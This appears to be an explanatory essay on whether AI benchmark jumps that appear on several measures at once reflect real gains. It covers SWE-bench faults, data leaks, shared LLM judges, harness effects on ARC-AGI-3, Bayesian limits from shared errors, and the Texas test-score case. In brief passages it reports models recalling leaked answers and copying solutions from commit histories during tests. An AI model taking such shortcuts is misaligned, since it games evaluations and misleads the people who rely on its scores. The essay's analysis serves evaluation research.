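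Such faults lower every model's score, which doesn't by itself create a bend in the trend, but they also lower the highest score a model can reach. The faulty tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, scores would stop rising at about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI asked whether the models or the data set had caused the slowdown. Scores on SWE-bench Pro would also flatten below 100%, so an analyst could find the same slowdown on both benchmarks even if it came entirely from bad tests.

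The same faults can produce a false jump when a model knows what the tests require. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The engineers labelled 34.1% of the tasks as broken, but for 9.4% of all tasks the fault they chose most often was overly lax tests, which help models. That leaves about 25% with faults that mainly hurt models. If no model could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 75%. The best score is above that, perhaps because models guessed the required names or remembered them from training, or because the engineers were too strict. Going by the LessWrong audit, the highest possible score could be up to 85%.

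To check whether two benchmarks share this kind of fault, the analyst can read how each builder collected the tasks, have people check a sample of tasks from each, and recompute the scores without the faulty ones. If the break still appears in both sets of recomputed scores, those tasks did not cause it. Pairing a benchmark that reuses existing material with one whose builders wrote new tasks reduces the risk of a shared fault.

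Leaked test data is harder to exclude, because developers train models on huge collections of public text and code. A collection that includes one public benchmark probably includes others from the same period, so two benchmarks with no overlap can leak into the same model. To look for leaks from SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task's description, original fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns. Another model graded how much task-specific detail each answer revealed. Each of the three models questioned reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the task's ID number.

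Because a questioner that has the answer might reveal it, OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for hints and manually reviewed the ones it published. This method can show that a model saw some of the tasks, but not how many points it gained from having seen them. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible come closer to measuring that gain. In one, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced an option that the hidden tests required.

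An analyst can also compare a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. A jump that appears only on the older questions points to leakage. Benchmark builders can reduce the risk by keeping questions private, protecting files with passwords, or planting canary strings, which are unusual pieces of text that let developers find the test in their training data and remove it. When OpenAI questioned models about SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory.

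Answers can also leak during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes. Searching the training data would not reveal this copying. Testers can detect it by reading the models' transcripts and prevent it by deleting the histories before the test.

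### Common formats and scorers

The format of a test can affect scores as much as the ability being tested does, as it did in the schoolchildren's ratings that Campbell and Fiske reprinted. They found the same in a 1937 study of laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst correlated at 0.87 when both were measured on an activity wheel, but hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in an obstruction box.

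In a multiple-choice benchmark, the model picks an option. In an exact-match benchmark, it writes an answer and a program compares that with the correct one. Long answers are often marked by a second language model, called an *LLM judge*. Each format can produce its own break in scores. For example, a new model that follows formatting instructions better will gain on every exact-match test where earlier models gave the right answer but added words that the program could not match.

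*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of how much the format matters for AI. The researchers tested 53 models, from very small ones to systems with 685 billion parameters, on 56 benchmarks (17 of capabilities and 39 of safety), using a sample of 1,000 questions for each large benchmark. They labeled each benchmark by what its builders claim it measures, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests).

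Four benchmarks barely separated the best model from the middle one, so Desai and colleagues dropped them. They dropped four more because these ranked models differently from HELM, an earlier evaluation project. The rankings apparently differed because some models gave good answers in the wrong form. For every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they ranked the models on both and calculated the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If the labels are right, two reasoning benchmarks should correlate more strongly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

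Desai and colleagues found that, excluding summarisation, pairs of benchmarks with the same capability label agreed no more on average than pairs with different labels. When they tried to predict how models would answer individual questions, treating knowledge and reasoning as a single ability worked about as well as treating them as two. Benchmarks of safety concepts such as refusal and bias often disagreed with others that had the same label. BBQ-accuracy, intended as a test of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell from the passage, and a model can miss that through poor reasoning as well as through bias.

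Desai and colleagues then examined whether shared format or shared concept better explained the agreement among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. Because each benchmark appears in many pairs, they used a partial Mantel test, which judges significance by reshuffling the benchmarks. When they sorted the benchmarks into three formats, the coefficient for shared format was 0.275, about twice the 0.138 for shared concept. When they divided the benchmarks only by whether they used an LLM judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and that for concept fell to −0.058, which gives no evidence that a shared concept raised agreement.

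The 0.526 probably overstates the effect of the judge. In this data set, all the benchmarks with LLM judges are safety tests, while the reasoning and comprehension tests use multiple choice or exact match. A reasoning benchmark paired with a comprehension benchmark therefore counts as "same format, different concept", and such pairs agree closely anyway, perhaps because larger models are better at both. Desai and colleagues did not control for this general ability. A better clue to the effect of format is a single refusal benchmark in multiple-choice form, which ranked models more like the other multiple-choice tests than like the judged refusal tests. Changing the judge model on four benchmarks barely changed the results.

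The study has two further limits as evidence about breaks. Every test consisted of one prompt and one answer, so the results may not apply to the long coding tasks or games at issue in recent disputes. Rankings also hide the size of a jump. A company's new model ranks first whether it leads by 2 points or by 30, so two benchmarks could rank all 53 models identically even if only one showed a jump. Desai and colleagues show that common formats make benchmarks rank models alike, which is a reason to suspect that they also make benchmarks break together, but we can't calculate a false-break rate from their figures.

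Different LLM judges also make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Choosing better judges does not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors correlate more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and Hossain and colleagues found strong correlation among the best judges even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another type of automated judge often went wrong on the same answers.

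Suppose most judges favour long, confident answers, and a new model writes longer and more confidently than the last. Its scores will tend to jump on judged benchmarks, even ones with different builders and different judges. To check for this, people can mark a sample of answers from both models and compare their marks with the judges' scores to see whether the judges overrate the new model more than the old one. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples like these to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share.

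The simplest way to reduce the risk is to use measures with different scorers, such as one with exact answers and one that people mark by hand. When that isn't possible, a control measure that has the same format but tests a different ability can help. If two judged mathematics benchmarks jump while a judged history benchmark stays on trend, a general bias in the judges is unlikely to explain the jump.

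### Common harnesses, budgets and reporters

A change of harness can move a score as much as a new model does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The non-profit ARC Prize scores a model on it by comparing how many actions the model needs with how many a typical person needs. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness on the same unpublished games.

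With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses conversations that get too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect two months earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from this explanation, but ARC Prize's own comparison with Astra also supports it.

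Newspapers and websites, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a rise of 92 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, unlike Astra's. With the Standard harness for both models, the rise is 55 points, which is still a huge improvement. The change of harness accounts for the other 37 points.

The token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce while working, can matter as much. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at its highest. With the Provider Adapter, all six settings scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. An analyst who treats the budget as a minor detail could therefore be badly wrong, depending on the harness.

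A harness can affect scores on many benchmarks because the same features help with any long task. OpenAI mentions an earlier public benchmark on which its models scored poorly for the same reason. If several testers started preserving reasoning between steps in the same month, scores could jump on games, coding tasks and web research even though no model had changed. The best way to detect this is to run an older model with the new harness. If its score rises by about as much, the harness caused the jump.

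To reduce the risk, each benchmark should use the same harness for all models, so that its trend is consistent, but different benchmarks should use different harnesses, so that one fault cannot distort every trend. However, developers now train models to rely on preserved reasoning, so an old harness that discards it may hide a real gain. ARC Prize now publishes scores with and without preserved reasoning and treats them as measuring different things.

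Many scores come from the company that sells the model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives only the 99.9% figure in its opening summary. ARC Prize measured that score, but OpenAI chose which of two valid results to put first. A developer can make similar choices about harness, budget and number of attempts on every benchmark it reports, and each can raise the score a little. If a company begins to tune its settings more carefully with one release, all its published scores will rise together.

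The analyst can detect this by comparing the developer's scores with an outsider's for both the old model and the new one. A constant gap is harmless, but a gap that widens at the break is a warning sign. Using scores from outside testers reduces the risk. For example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, runs all models in the same set-up, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. But if CAIS supplied the scores for every measure in a comparison, its set-up would become a shared source of error.

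### Common statistical models and selected tasks

The same mathematical assumptions can also produce a false bend in two indices at once. The ECI and Anthropic's AECI use the same S-shaped curve and share much of their public data, so a bend in both is partly the same evidence counted twice. The same is true of a bend in both the ECI and ARC-AGI, because ARC-AGI scores are among the ECI's inputs.

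If the curve gives too little credit for gains near the top of a benchmark, both indices will slow down when the best models approach the ceilings of those indices' benchmarks. Other assumptions can fail too. Desai and colleagues used the simplest form of item response theory, which cannot describe two benchmarks that rank models in opposite orders. Better models did worse on some safety tests, so the researchers had to reverse those scores before fitting the model.

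An analyst can detect shared sources of error by refitting the index with a different curve, leaving out one benchmark at a time, and checking whether the bend appears in the raw scores. To avoid these errors, the analyst can compare the index with measures that are not among its inputs and do not depend on its curve. Plain scores on other benchmarks meet both conditions, although they have ceilings of their own.

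Benchmark builders can also create a common break by choosing tasks that separate the models available at the time. They have good reason to, because a test that every model passes can't tell models apart. ARC Prize, for example, says that its series has to advance along with AI. Suppose three groups build benchmarks in the same spring, and each keeps only the questions that some current models solve and others fail. On all three tests, scores will rise fastest with ability near the level of that spring's best models. Older models will score close to zero, and the next few models' scores will jump on all three, even if ability keeps rising at the same steady pace. One suspicion about the 2024 acceleration is that newer benchmarks created it this way.

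When benchmark builders choose questions that models fail, they also collect faulty questions, because models fail those whatever their ability. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, more than half of the tasks that o3 kept failing turned out to be faulty. If builders choose questions that one model got wrong, they also include some that it missed by bad luck, and the next model will appear to improve when it answers those correctly.

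The analyst can plot each break against both the benchmark's release date and the models' release dates. Breaks caused by better models should fall on the same model release regardless of the benchmark's age, whereas breaks caused by selection should appear soon after each benchmark is published, and so at different times for old and new benchmarks. To reduce the problem, the analyst can include at least one measure that was built well before the break and on which scores can still rise, or one with questions of widely varying difficulty.

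### When developers train for one kind of task

A different problem arises when a company trains its models intensively on one kind of task. The scores then rise because the models really are better at something, so no measure is wrong, but an analyst can make the mistake of describing the gain too broadly.

Suppose a company trains a model on thousands of exercises in which it must repair a public software project until the tests pass. The model's scores then jump on three independent benchmarks of this type, each with fresh tasks, honest scoring and its own harness. The agreement is good evidence that the model has become better at repairing software, but much weaker evidence that it has improved at software engineering, which also includes deciding what to build, writing code that others can maintain, and talking to customers. A fourth benchmark of the same type would not show whether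 the model has improved at those things too.

A knack for guessing what hidden tests require is part of the ability if the claim is about passing those tests, but a source of error if the claim is about writing good software. Campbell and Fiske noted that what one tester treats as an unwanted habit of answering may be the trait another wants to study. Researchers still disagree about where to draw the line between trait and error, and *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, a recent attempt to update Campbell and Fiske's method, lists "ambiguous trait-method distinctions" among the obstacles to the method's wider use.

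An analyst can detect a narrow gain by testing tasks that require the ability being measured but that developers had little reason or opportunity to practise. For coding, these might include having engineers review a large design, or measuring how much of a model's code a team keeps after a month. A jump on both the practised and unpractised tasks supports the claim of a broad gain. If scores jump only on the practised tasks, the analyst can still report the gain under a narrower name, such as "repairing public software projects".

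### Auditing two real benchmarks

An analyst who sees a jump on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro might be tempted to count two confirmations of better coding. The two benchmarks differ in obvious ways. CAIS describes 500 tasks in Python for one and 731 public tasks in four programming languages for the other. Going through the routes with the evidence from OpenAI's two audits, CAIS and The Decoder gives the following result:

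| Route | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Could it move both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and sources | Bug reports and fixes from 12 public projects | Feature changes from public and private projects | Yes; developers' own tests cause similar faults |
| Leaked answers | All models that OpenAI questioned recalled some tasks | Rarer, milder recall; some models copied from commit histories | Yes, though probably more on Verified |
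| Format and scorer | Hidden tests that run automatically | Hidden tests that run automatically | Yes |
| Harness and token budget | Varies with the tester | Varies with the tester | Yes, if one tester ran both |
| Who reports | Mostly developers | Developers; CAIS also tests | Yes, if both scores come from the developer |
| Statistical model | None; a plain pass rate | None; a plain pass rate | No |
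| Selection of tasks | Engineers removed unfair tasks | Builders wanted longer, harder tasks | Less likely; the aims differed |
| Training for one kind of task | Changing existing software | Changing existing software | Yes; a real but perhaps narrow gain |

A jump on both benchmarks would be decent evidence against a few explanations, such as a quirk of Python or a leak that affected only the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It would be weak evidence against explanations that could raise both scores, such as memorized public code, skill at guessing what hidden tests require, or training on similar tasks. If the model's developer also supplied both scores, the analyst should count the pair as little more than one measure.

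The entries under harness and reporting are the easiest to improve, because another tester can run the old and new models again. Those under sources, leaks and scoring need a different test. OpenAI mentions GDPval, which would change all three because experts write its tasks in private and trained reviewers grade each answer as a whole. But GDPval covers professional work in general, so an unchanged score could just mean that the model had improved at coding and not at other jobs. A small set of new, private coding tasks, graded by engineers who do not know which model wrote each answer, would be a better third measure, even with far fewer tasks than either SWE-bench benchmark.

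## Calculating how much agreement proves

Bayes' rule can turn rough estimates of how often measures err, separately and together, into a probability that the ability changed. Nobody has good estimates of these error rates for AI benchmarks, but invented values can show which ones matter most. Suppose each measure has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-break rate of 0.1, and the *prior*, the probability assigned to a change before seeing the scores, is 20%.

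### From one break to three

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 model releases of this kind, the ability changed in 200 and stayed on trend in 800. A measure shows a break from trend in 160 of the 200 and a false break in 80 of the 800. Of the 240 breaks, 160 are real, so a break on one measure raises the probability that the ability changed from 20% to 67%.

To put this in general form, write Bayes' rule once for "change" and once for "no change", and divide the first by the second. The overall probability of a break cancels, which leaves

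$$\frac{P(\text{change}\mid\text{break})}{P(\text{no change}\mid\text{break})}=\frac{P(\text{change})}{P(\text{no change})}\times\frac{P(\text{break}\mid\text{change})}{P(\text{break}\mid\text{no change})}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the break is if the ability changed than if it didn't. Here it is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The prior odds are 1 to 4, so the odds after the break are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1, which is the same 67%.

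If three measures have independent errors and all of them break, their likelihood ratios multiply to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. The odds of a real change become 128 to 1, a probability of 99.2%. Among the 1,000 releases, all three measures break in about 102 of the 200 releases with a real change and, on average, in fewer than one of the other 800.

The figure of 512 is valid only if the analyst picked the three measures before seeing any of their scores. More often, somebody notices a jump on benchmark A and then looks at B and C. If that person was watching 20 benchmarks with independent errors, there is an 88% chance that at least one would show a false break, so finding a break somewhere proves almost nothing. It is more cautious to leave A out and count only B and C, which gives a ratio of 64 and a probability of 94%.

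The false-break rate of 0.1 is also too low for some methods. The two-line search that Ho and colleagues simulated found false accelerations 38% of the time. At that rate, three agreeing measures give a likelihood ratio of only about 9 and a 70% probability of a change, even with independent errors.

### When one fault can move every measure

Now suppose that in 5% of the releases without a real change, a single fault, such as leaked answers, moves all the measures together. Call this probability $c$. If $s$ is the sensitivity and $f$ the false-break rate from other causes, the likelihood ratio when all $n$ measures break is

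$$\frac{s^n}{c+(1-c)f^n}$$

The formula ignores shared errors that happen alongside a real change. Including them would make little difference when there are only a few measures. With three, it would raise the ratio from 10.0 to 10.5.

With three measures, the numerator is 0.512 and the denominator is 0.051, so the ratio falls from 512 to about 10 and the probability of a change falls from 99% to about 72%. A single measure now has a ratio of 5.5, which gives a probability of 58%, so two extra measures that agree with it add about 14 percentage points.

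Of the 1,000 releases, 800 have no change, and in 40 of those the shared fault makes all three measures show a break. Coincidence accounts for fewer than one such case. Almost all the remaining doubt therefore comes from the shared fault, and adding a fourth measure with the same fault would not remove it.

The possibility of a shared error limits how much agreement can prove. The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least $c$, so the ratio can't exceed $1/c$, however many measures the analyst adds and however sensitive they are. If $c$ is 5%, the ratio is at most 20, which can raise a prior of 20% to at most 83%. Raising that prior to 95% takes a ratio of 76, so $c$ would have to be below about 1.3%.

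| Probability of a shared error | 1 measure breaks | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 94% | 99.2% | 99.9% | none |
| 1% | 65% | 89% | 92% | 91% | 96% |
| 5% | 58% | 73% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| 20% | 42% | 43% | 39% | 34% | 56% |

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same kind of limit in cryptography. Security software often has to check that a large number is prime. One common test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most one time in four, so each repetition cuts the error rate at least fourfold, and engineers repeat it until the calculated rate is about $2^{-128}$. But a stray memory error can alter the program so that it accepts every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the probability of this at about $2.6\times10^{-13}$ for a program that stays in memory for a month. Repeating the test can't bring the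 true error rate below that probability, which is more than $2^{80}$ times the rate the engineers wanted.

### When unanimity is a warning

In the last three rows of the table, the probability that the change is real eventually falls as more measures agree. Each measure should miss a real change one time in five, so all four will detect it only 41% of the time, while the shared fault moves all four every time. The more measures there are, the more strongly unanimous agreement favors the fault over a real change.

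Gunn and colleagues illustrate the effect with a Roman pot found in Britain. A laboratory test for British clay has a 30% error rate, and 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test positive 90% of the time, wherever the pot was made. If every test is positive, confidence that the pot is British rises from 50% to a peak at five tests. Further positive results make the additive more likely, so confidence falls back towards 50%.

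Gunn and colleagues then apply the calculation to police line-ups, with error rates from experiments on eyewitnesses. If 1% of line-ups are so badly run that nine witnesses in ten pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty, confidence in guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even with one bad line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. They suspect that the failure rates they assumed are too low. They also cite an ancient Jewish law under which a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, voted to condemn him.

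By the same arithmetic, the probability of a change is 97% if three of four measures break from trend and the fourth doesn't, compared with 67% if all four break. The exception raises the probability because it rules out a fault that always moves all four measures. If the fault instead moves each measure nine times in ten, the figures are 85% and 76%, so the exception still helps but by much less.

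The warning also doesn't apply if the measures are very sensitive, because a real change would then move all of them too. It applies most to measures that were unlikely to show the change clearly. If one benchmark was near its ceiling and another had a short, noisy history, clean breaks on both are a reason to look again for a common cause.

### When one measure of four breaks

Flat lines have likelihood ratios too. If the ability changed, a measure with sensitivity 0.8 stays on trend 20% of the time, and if it didn't change, 90% of the time. Each flat line therefore multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Suppose A breaks while B, C and D stay on trend, and all errors are independent. The combined ratio is

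$$8\times0.22^3\approx0.088$$

and the probability that the ability changed is about 2%. The three flat lines have more than cancelled A's break, leaving the analyst far more doubtful than before anyone ran a test.

If B, C and D are near their floors and have a sensitivity of only 0.2, each is almost as likely to stay flat after a real change (80%) as without one (90%). The combined likelihood ratio is then about 5.6 and the probability of a real change about 58%, not far below the 67% from A's break alone. The published chart would look the same whether B, C and D were sensitive or not, so a verdict on a lone break depends largely on an estimate of their sensitivity.

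The 2% figure also assumes that the three sensitive measures miss changes independently. If they instead miss a change together, perhaps because the same old harness hides the new model's gains on all of them, the chance of three flat lines after a real change is 20% rather than 0.8%. The probability that a change occurred then rises from 2% to about 35%. Shared insensitivity therefore weakens the evidence against a break that appears on only one measure, much as shared error weakens the evidence for a break that several measures show.

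### The effective number of measures

Analysts sometimes summarise dependence in a single figure, the number of independent measures that would be worth as much as the ones they have. If $n$ measures have errors of the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

The average of $m$ independent measures has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number

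$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten LLM judges whose errors correlate at 0.21, as in the panel that Hossain and colleagues studied, are equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding judges with the same error correlation $\rho$ raises that number toward $1/\rho$, which here is just under 5.

The formula describes how far an average of noisy scores, such as the mean of ten grades, is likely to be from the true value. The correlation in the formula must be between the benchmarks' errors. Raw scores correlate much more strongly, so using their correlation would make any set of sound benchmarks look like a single benchmark.

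The effective number of measures can't be used to calculate the probability that all the measures break falsely together. In the example with a 5% shared error, two measures' false breaks correlate at 0.31, so any number of such measures is worth at most 3.2 independent ones. Raising the single-measure ratio of 5.5 to the power 3.2 gives more than 200, but the true ratio can never exceed 20. Pairwise correlation is the wrong summary because the average can be the same whether one fault hits every measure or several faults each hit a pair. Three false breaks together are much rarer in the second case.

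### The dispute over varied evidence

Philosophers have argued for decades about why agreement between different methods is convincing, and some doubt that more independence always helps. Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that if several kinds of microscope show the same structure in a cell, we have more reason to think the structure is real, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if instruments that work in different ways all produced the same artefact. The physicist Jean Perrin had earlier argued for atoms in a similar way, since thirteen methods of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) gave consistent results. Wimsatt expressed the idea as a formula in which, if each of $n$ independent methods misleads with probability $p$, all of them mislead together with probability $p^n$, which shrinks with every method added.

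Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, used a simple model to challenge the general rule that two positive reports are more convincing from two independent instruments than from one instrument used twice. In the model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable, with probability $r$, or useless, in which case it gives a positive report at random with probability $a$. Two positive reports from the same instrument are more convincing whenever $(1-a)(1-r)$ is greater than one half.

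Suppose each instrument reports directly on whether an ability changed and has a 20% chance of being reliable ($r=0.2$), and an unreliable instrument gives a positive report 20% of the time ($a=0.2$). Two positive reports then have a likelihood ratio of 5.1 if they come from independent instruments and 7.3 if they come from the same one. An unreliable instrument would give two positives only 4% of the time, so the second report is good evidence that the instrument is reliable, which makes both reports more believable. With two instruments, each report is evidence only of its own instrument's reliability. Bovens and Hartmann see a conflict here between two intuitions, that independence is valuable and that we should put more trust in an instrument that keeps giving consistent answers. The gain in trust matters more when we distrusted the instrument to begin with.

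The model assumes that unreliable instruments behave like coin flips. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that unreliable sources in science are usually biased, so they repeat their mistakes. If an economist's data have a hidden confounding factor, recalculating a correlation on the same computer gives the same misleading answer. His other example is OPERA, the experiment that in 2011 seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. An identical rerun would have convinced hardly anyone, because physicists suspected a fault in the set-up that would have recurred. The ICARUS experiment was more useful because it measured the same beam with a different detector.

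Claveau therefore assumed that an unreliable source is always biased in the same direction, so a second positive report from the same source adds no evidence. With the values above, the ratio stays at 2.25 after the second report, while two independent sources give 5.1. When the choice is between full independence and none, full independence always gives stronger evidence.

He then allowed partial independence and found exceptions again. If both sources are very unlikely to be reliable, making them slightly dependent can strengthen the evidence. The exceptions cover 10.3% of the possible combinations of $r$ and $a$, against 15.3% in Bovens and Hartmann's model, though Claveau warns against reading these shares as probabilities. None occurs when the prior trust in a source is above 0.18. Claveau and Grenier later concluded that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb. *Varieties of Error and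 Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) criticises both models because their unreliable instruments carry no information at all. In its own model, where unreliable instruments can carry some information, more varied evidence still sometimes confirms less, but in considerably fewer cases.

For AI benchmarks, Claveau's picture of bias is more realistic. A model that memorised leaked answers will score well on every rerun, and a lenient LLM judge will stay lenient. Rerunning does help against random variation between runs, which is closer to Bovens and Hartmann's coin flips. The exceptions to the rule also require sources we distrust from the start ($r$ below one half in their model), and an analyst who thought a benchmark was probably worthless would have little reason to consult it. So a more independent measure is usually the better choice.

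Schupbach would add a measure that can rule out a rival explanation, a choice that independence alone doesn't settle. He calculates that such a measure adds more support the more plausible the rival was beforehand and the better it explained the earlier results. As an example, the 5% shared error can be split into leaked answers (4%) and some other shared fault, such as a change of harness (1%). Scores on three public benchmarks have jumped, and the analyst adds a fourth benchmark whose questions are private, so a leak can't affect it. The table counts the cases left among the original 1,000 releases.

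| What happened | After three public benchmarks break | After the private one breaks too |
|---|---|---|
| The ability changed | 102.4 | 81.9 |
| Answers leaked | 32.0 | 3.2 |
| Another shared fault | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Coincidence | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a change | 72% | 88% |

A fourth public benchmark, vulnerable to both faults, would have lowered the probability to 67%. A benchmark that avoided the harness fault but not the leak would have left it at about 71%, because the harness fault was not the main concern.

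Stegenga's more basic objection, in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009), is that arguments from agreement assume that the evidence agrees, which he thinks it rarely does. Agreement can also mislead. According to one historical study he cites, several methods of preparing bacteria for the electron microscope all showed the mesosome, a bag-like structure that biologists now regard as an artefact. But Schupbach mentions a rival account in which mesosomes appeared only with some preparations, and this disagreement showed that they were artefacts.

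Stegenga's main example is influenza. Mathematical models and the spread of infection on a grounded aircraft suggested that the virus travels through the air, while doctors' experience and the pattern of outbreaks suggested that it needs close contact. A British government guideline on masks appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how that evidence was weighed. Stegenga argues that there is no agreed method for combining such results, and that when they conflict, having many kinds of evidence is the source of the problem. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, disputes this with examples from clinical research.

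Bayes' rule can combine conflicting results, as the case of one break in four showed, but people may disagree about its inputs. Suppose the private benchmark in the last example had stayed on trend. If its sensitivity is 0.8, the probability of a change falls from 72% to 41%, and a leak becomes the most likely explanation. If its sensitivity is 0.3, the probability falls only to 71%. Two analysts with the same scores and the same formula could therefore disagree about whether the models had improved. Stegenga is right that no accepted rule settles this, but the analysts can see from the calculation that they disagree about the private benchmark's sensitivity, which they can investigate.

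### Estimating the probability of a shared error

The most direct way to estimate $c$ is to list past occasions when the ability stayed on trend and count how often one fault moved all the measures anyway. But $c$ has to be small for agreement to prove much, and small probabilities take many observations to establish. Even an analyst who found no shared errors would need 59 such occasions to be 95% confident that $c$ is below 5%, and more than 220 to be equally confident that it is below 1.3%. Few AI benchmarks have been in use for long enough, and the analyst would also have to know on which occasions the ability really stayed on trend.

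Part of $c$ is easier to measure. If testers rerun one old model on every benchmark whenever the software or the token budget changes, after a few years they will know how often such changes move scores on several benchmarks together. They will learn nothing about leaks this way, since an old model can't learn answers published after its training.

The rest of $c$ has to come from judgement, and it helps to estimate each source of shared error separately. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that leaked answers moved all three benchmarks at 6%, a new harness at 5%, the developer's own tuning at 4%, and faults nobody has thought of at 2%. These add up to 17%, a slight overestimate if two can happen at once. Three agreeing breaks then give a probability of only 43%, no better than one break would give with the same risk of error. If an outside tester reruns the old and new models in one unchanged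 harness and the breaks remain, the harness and the tuning are ruled out as causes, $c$ falls to 8%, and the probability rises to 61%. That is a bigger gain than several more benchmarks would bring.

The allowance for unknown faults should never be zero, because it limits how high the likelihood ratio can go once the analyst has ruled out everything else. With an allowance of 2%, the ratio can't exceed 50, however thorough the other checks are.

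If even rough guesses at $c$ seem arbitrary, the analyst can instead calculate how large $c$ would have to be to change the conclusion. With the values used here, three agreeing breaks make a change more likely than not if $c$ is below about 13%, and at least 80% likely only if $c$ is below about 3%. Readers can compare these thresholds with their own view of the benchmarks. Someone who can't say whether $c$ is above or below 13% should treat the three breaks as one and look for a measure that the most plausible shared fault couldn't have affected.

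## When only one measure shows the break

If benchmark A leaves its trend while B, C and D stay on theirs, the break probably comes from A itself, provided that the other three could have registered a real change. In the invented example, dropping that condition raised the probability of a real change from 2% to 58%. To learn how well this inference works in practice, and what investigators find when they examine the suspect measure, we need actual cases in which only one measure broke from its trend and somebody investigated. Some of the best-documented cases come from schools and weather stations, whose records go back much further than those of AI benchmarks.

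### A state test that teachers knew well

In the 1990s Texas tested its pupils in reading and mathematics every year with the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS). Pupils had to pass it to graduate from high school, and the results affected teachers' and principals' evaluations and sometimes their pay. Scores rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) checked the rise against the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal programme that tests samples of pupils across the country.

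Teachers gave TAAS to their own classes, the state published the questions afterwards, and the next year's questions looked much like them. Trained consultants give NAEP, each pupil answers only a sample of the questions, and nobody's job depends on the result. Coaching for TAAS would therefore raise TAAS scores but do little for NAEP scores, while better reading would raise both.

To compare tests with different scales, Klein and colleagues divided each gain in the average score by the standard deviation of the scores. Between 1994 and 1998, Texas fourth-graders' reading scores on NAEP rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white pupils and 0.15 for pupils of colour. On TAAS, the gains ranged from 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group. The NAEP gains were less than half the TAAS gains for every group, and even those gains were not unique to Texas, because reading scores rose nationwide in those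 years.

NAEP could evidently have registered a bigger improvement in reading, because fourth-graders' mathematics scores in Texas rose by 0.25 to 0.43 on NAEP between 1992 and 1996, well ahead of the national average. The small reading gain is therefore informative, and the mathematics gain shows that the Texas miracle was partly real. TAAS gains in mathematics were larger still, so the fairest conclusion is that pupils improved and that TAAS exaggerated by how much. Jumps in AI scores that appear on only one measure may often be partly real and partly exaggerated too, and an analyst who asks only whether a jump is real or false will miss this.

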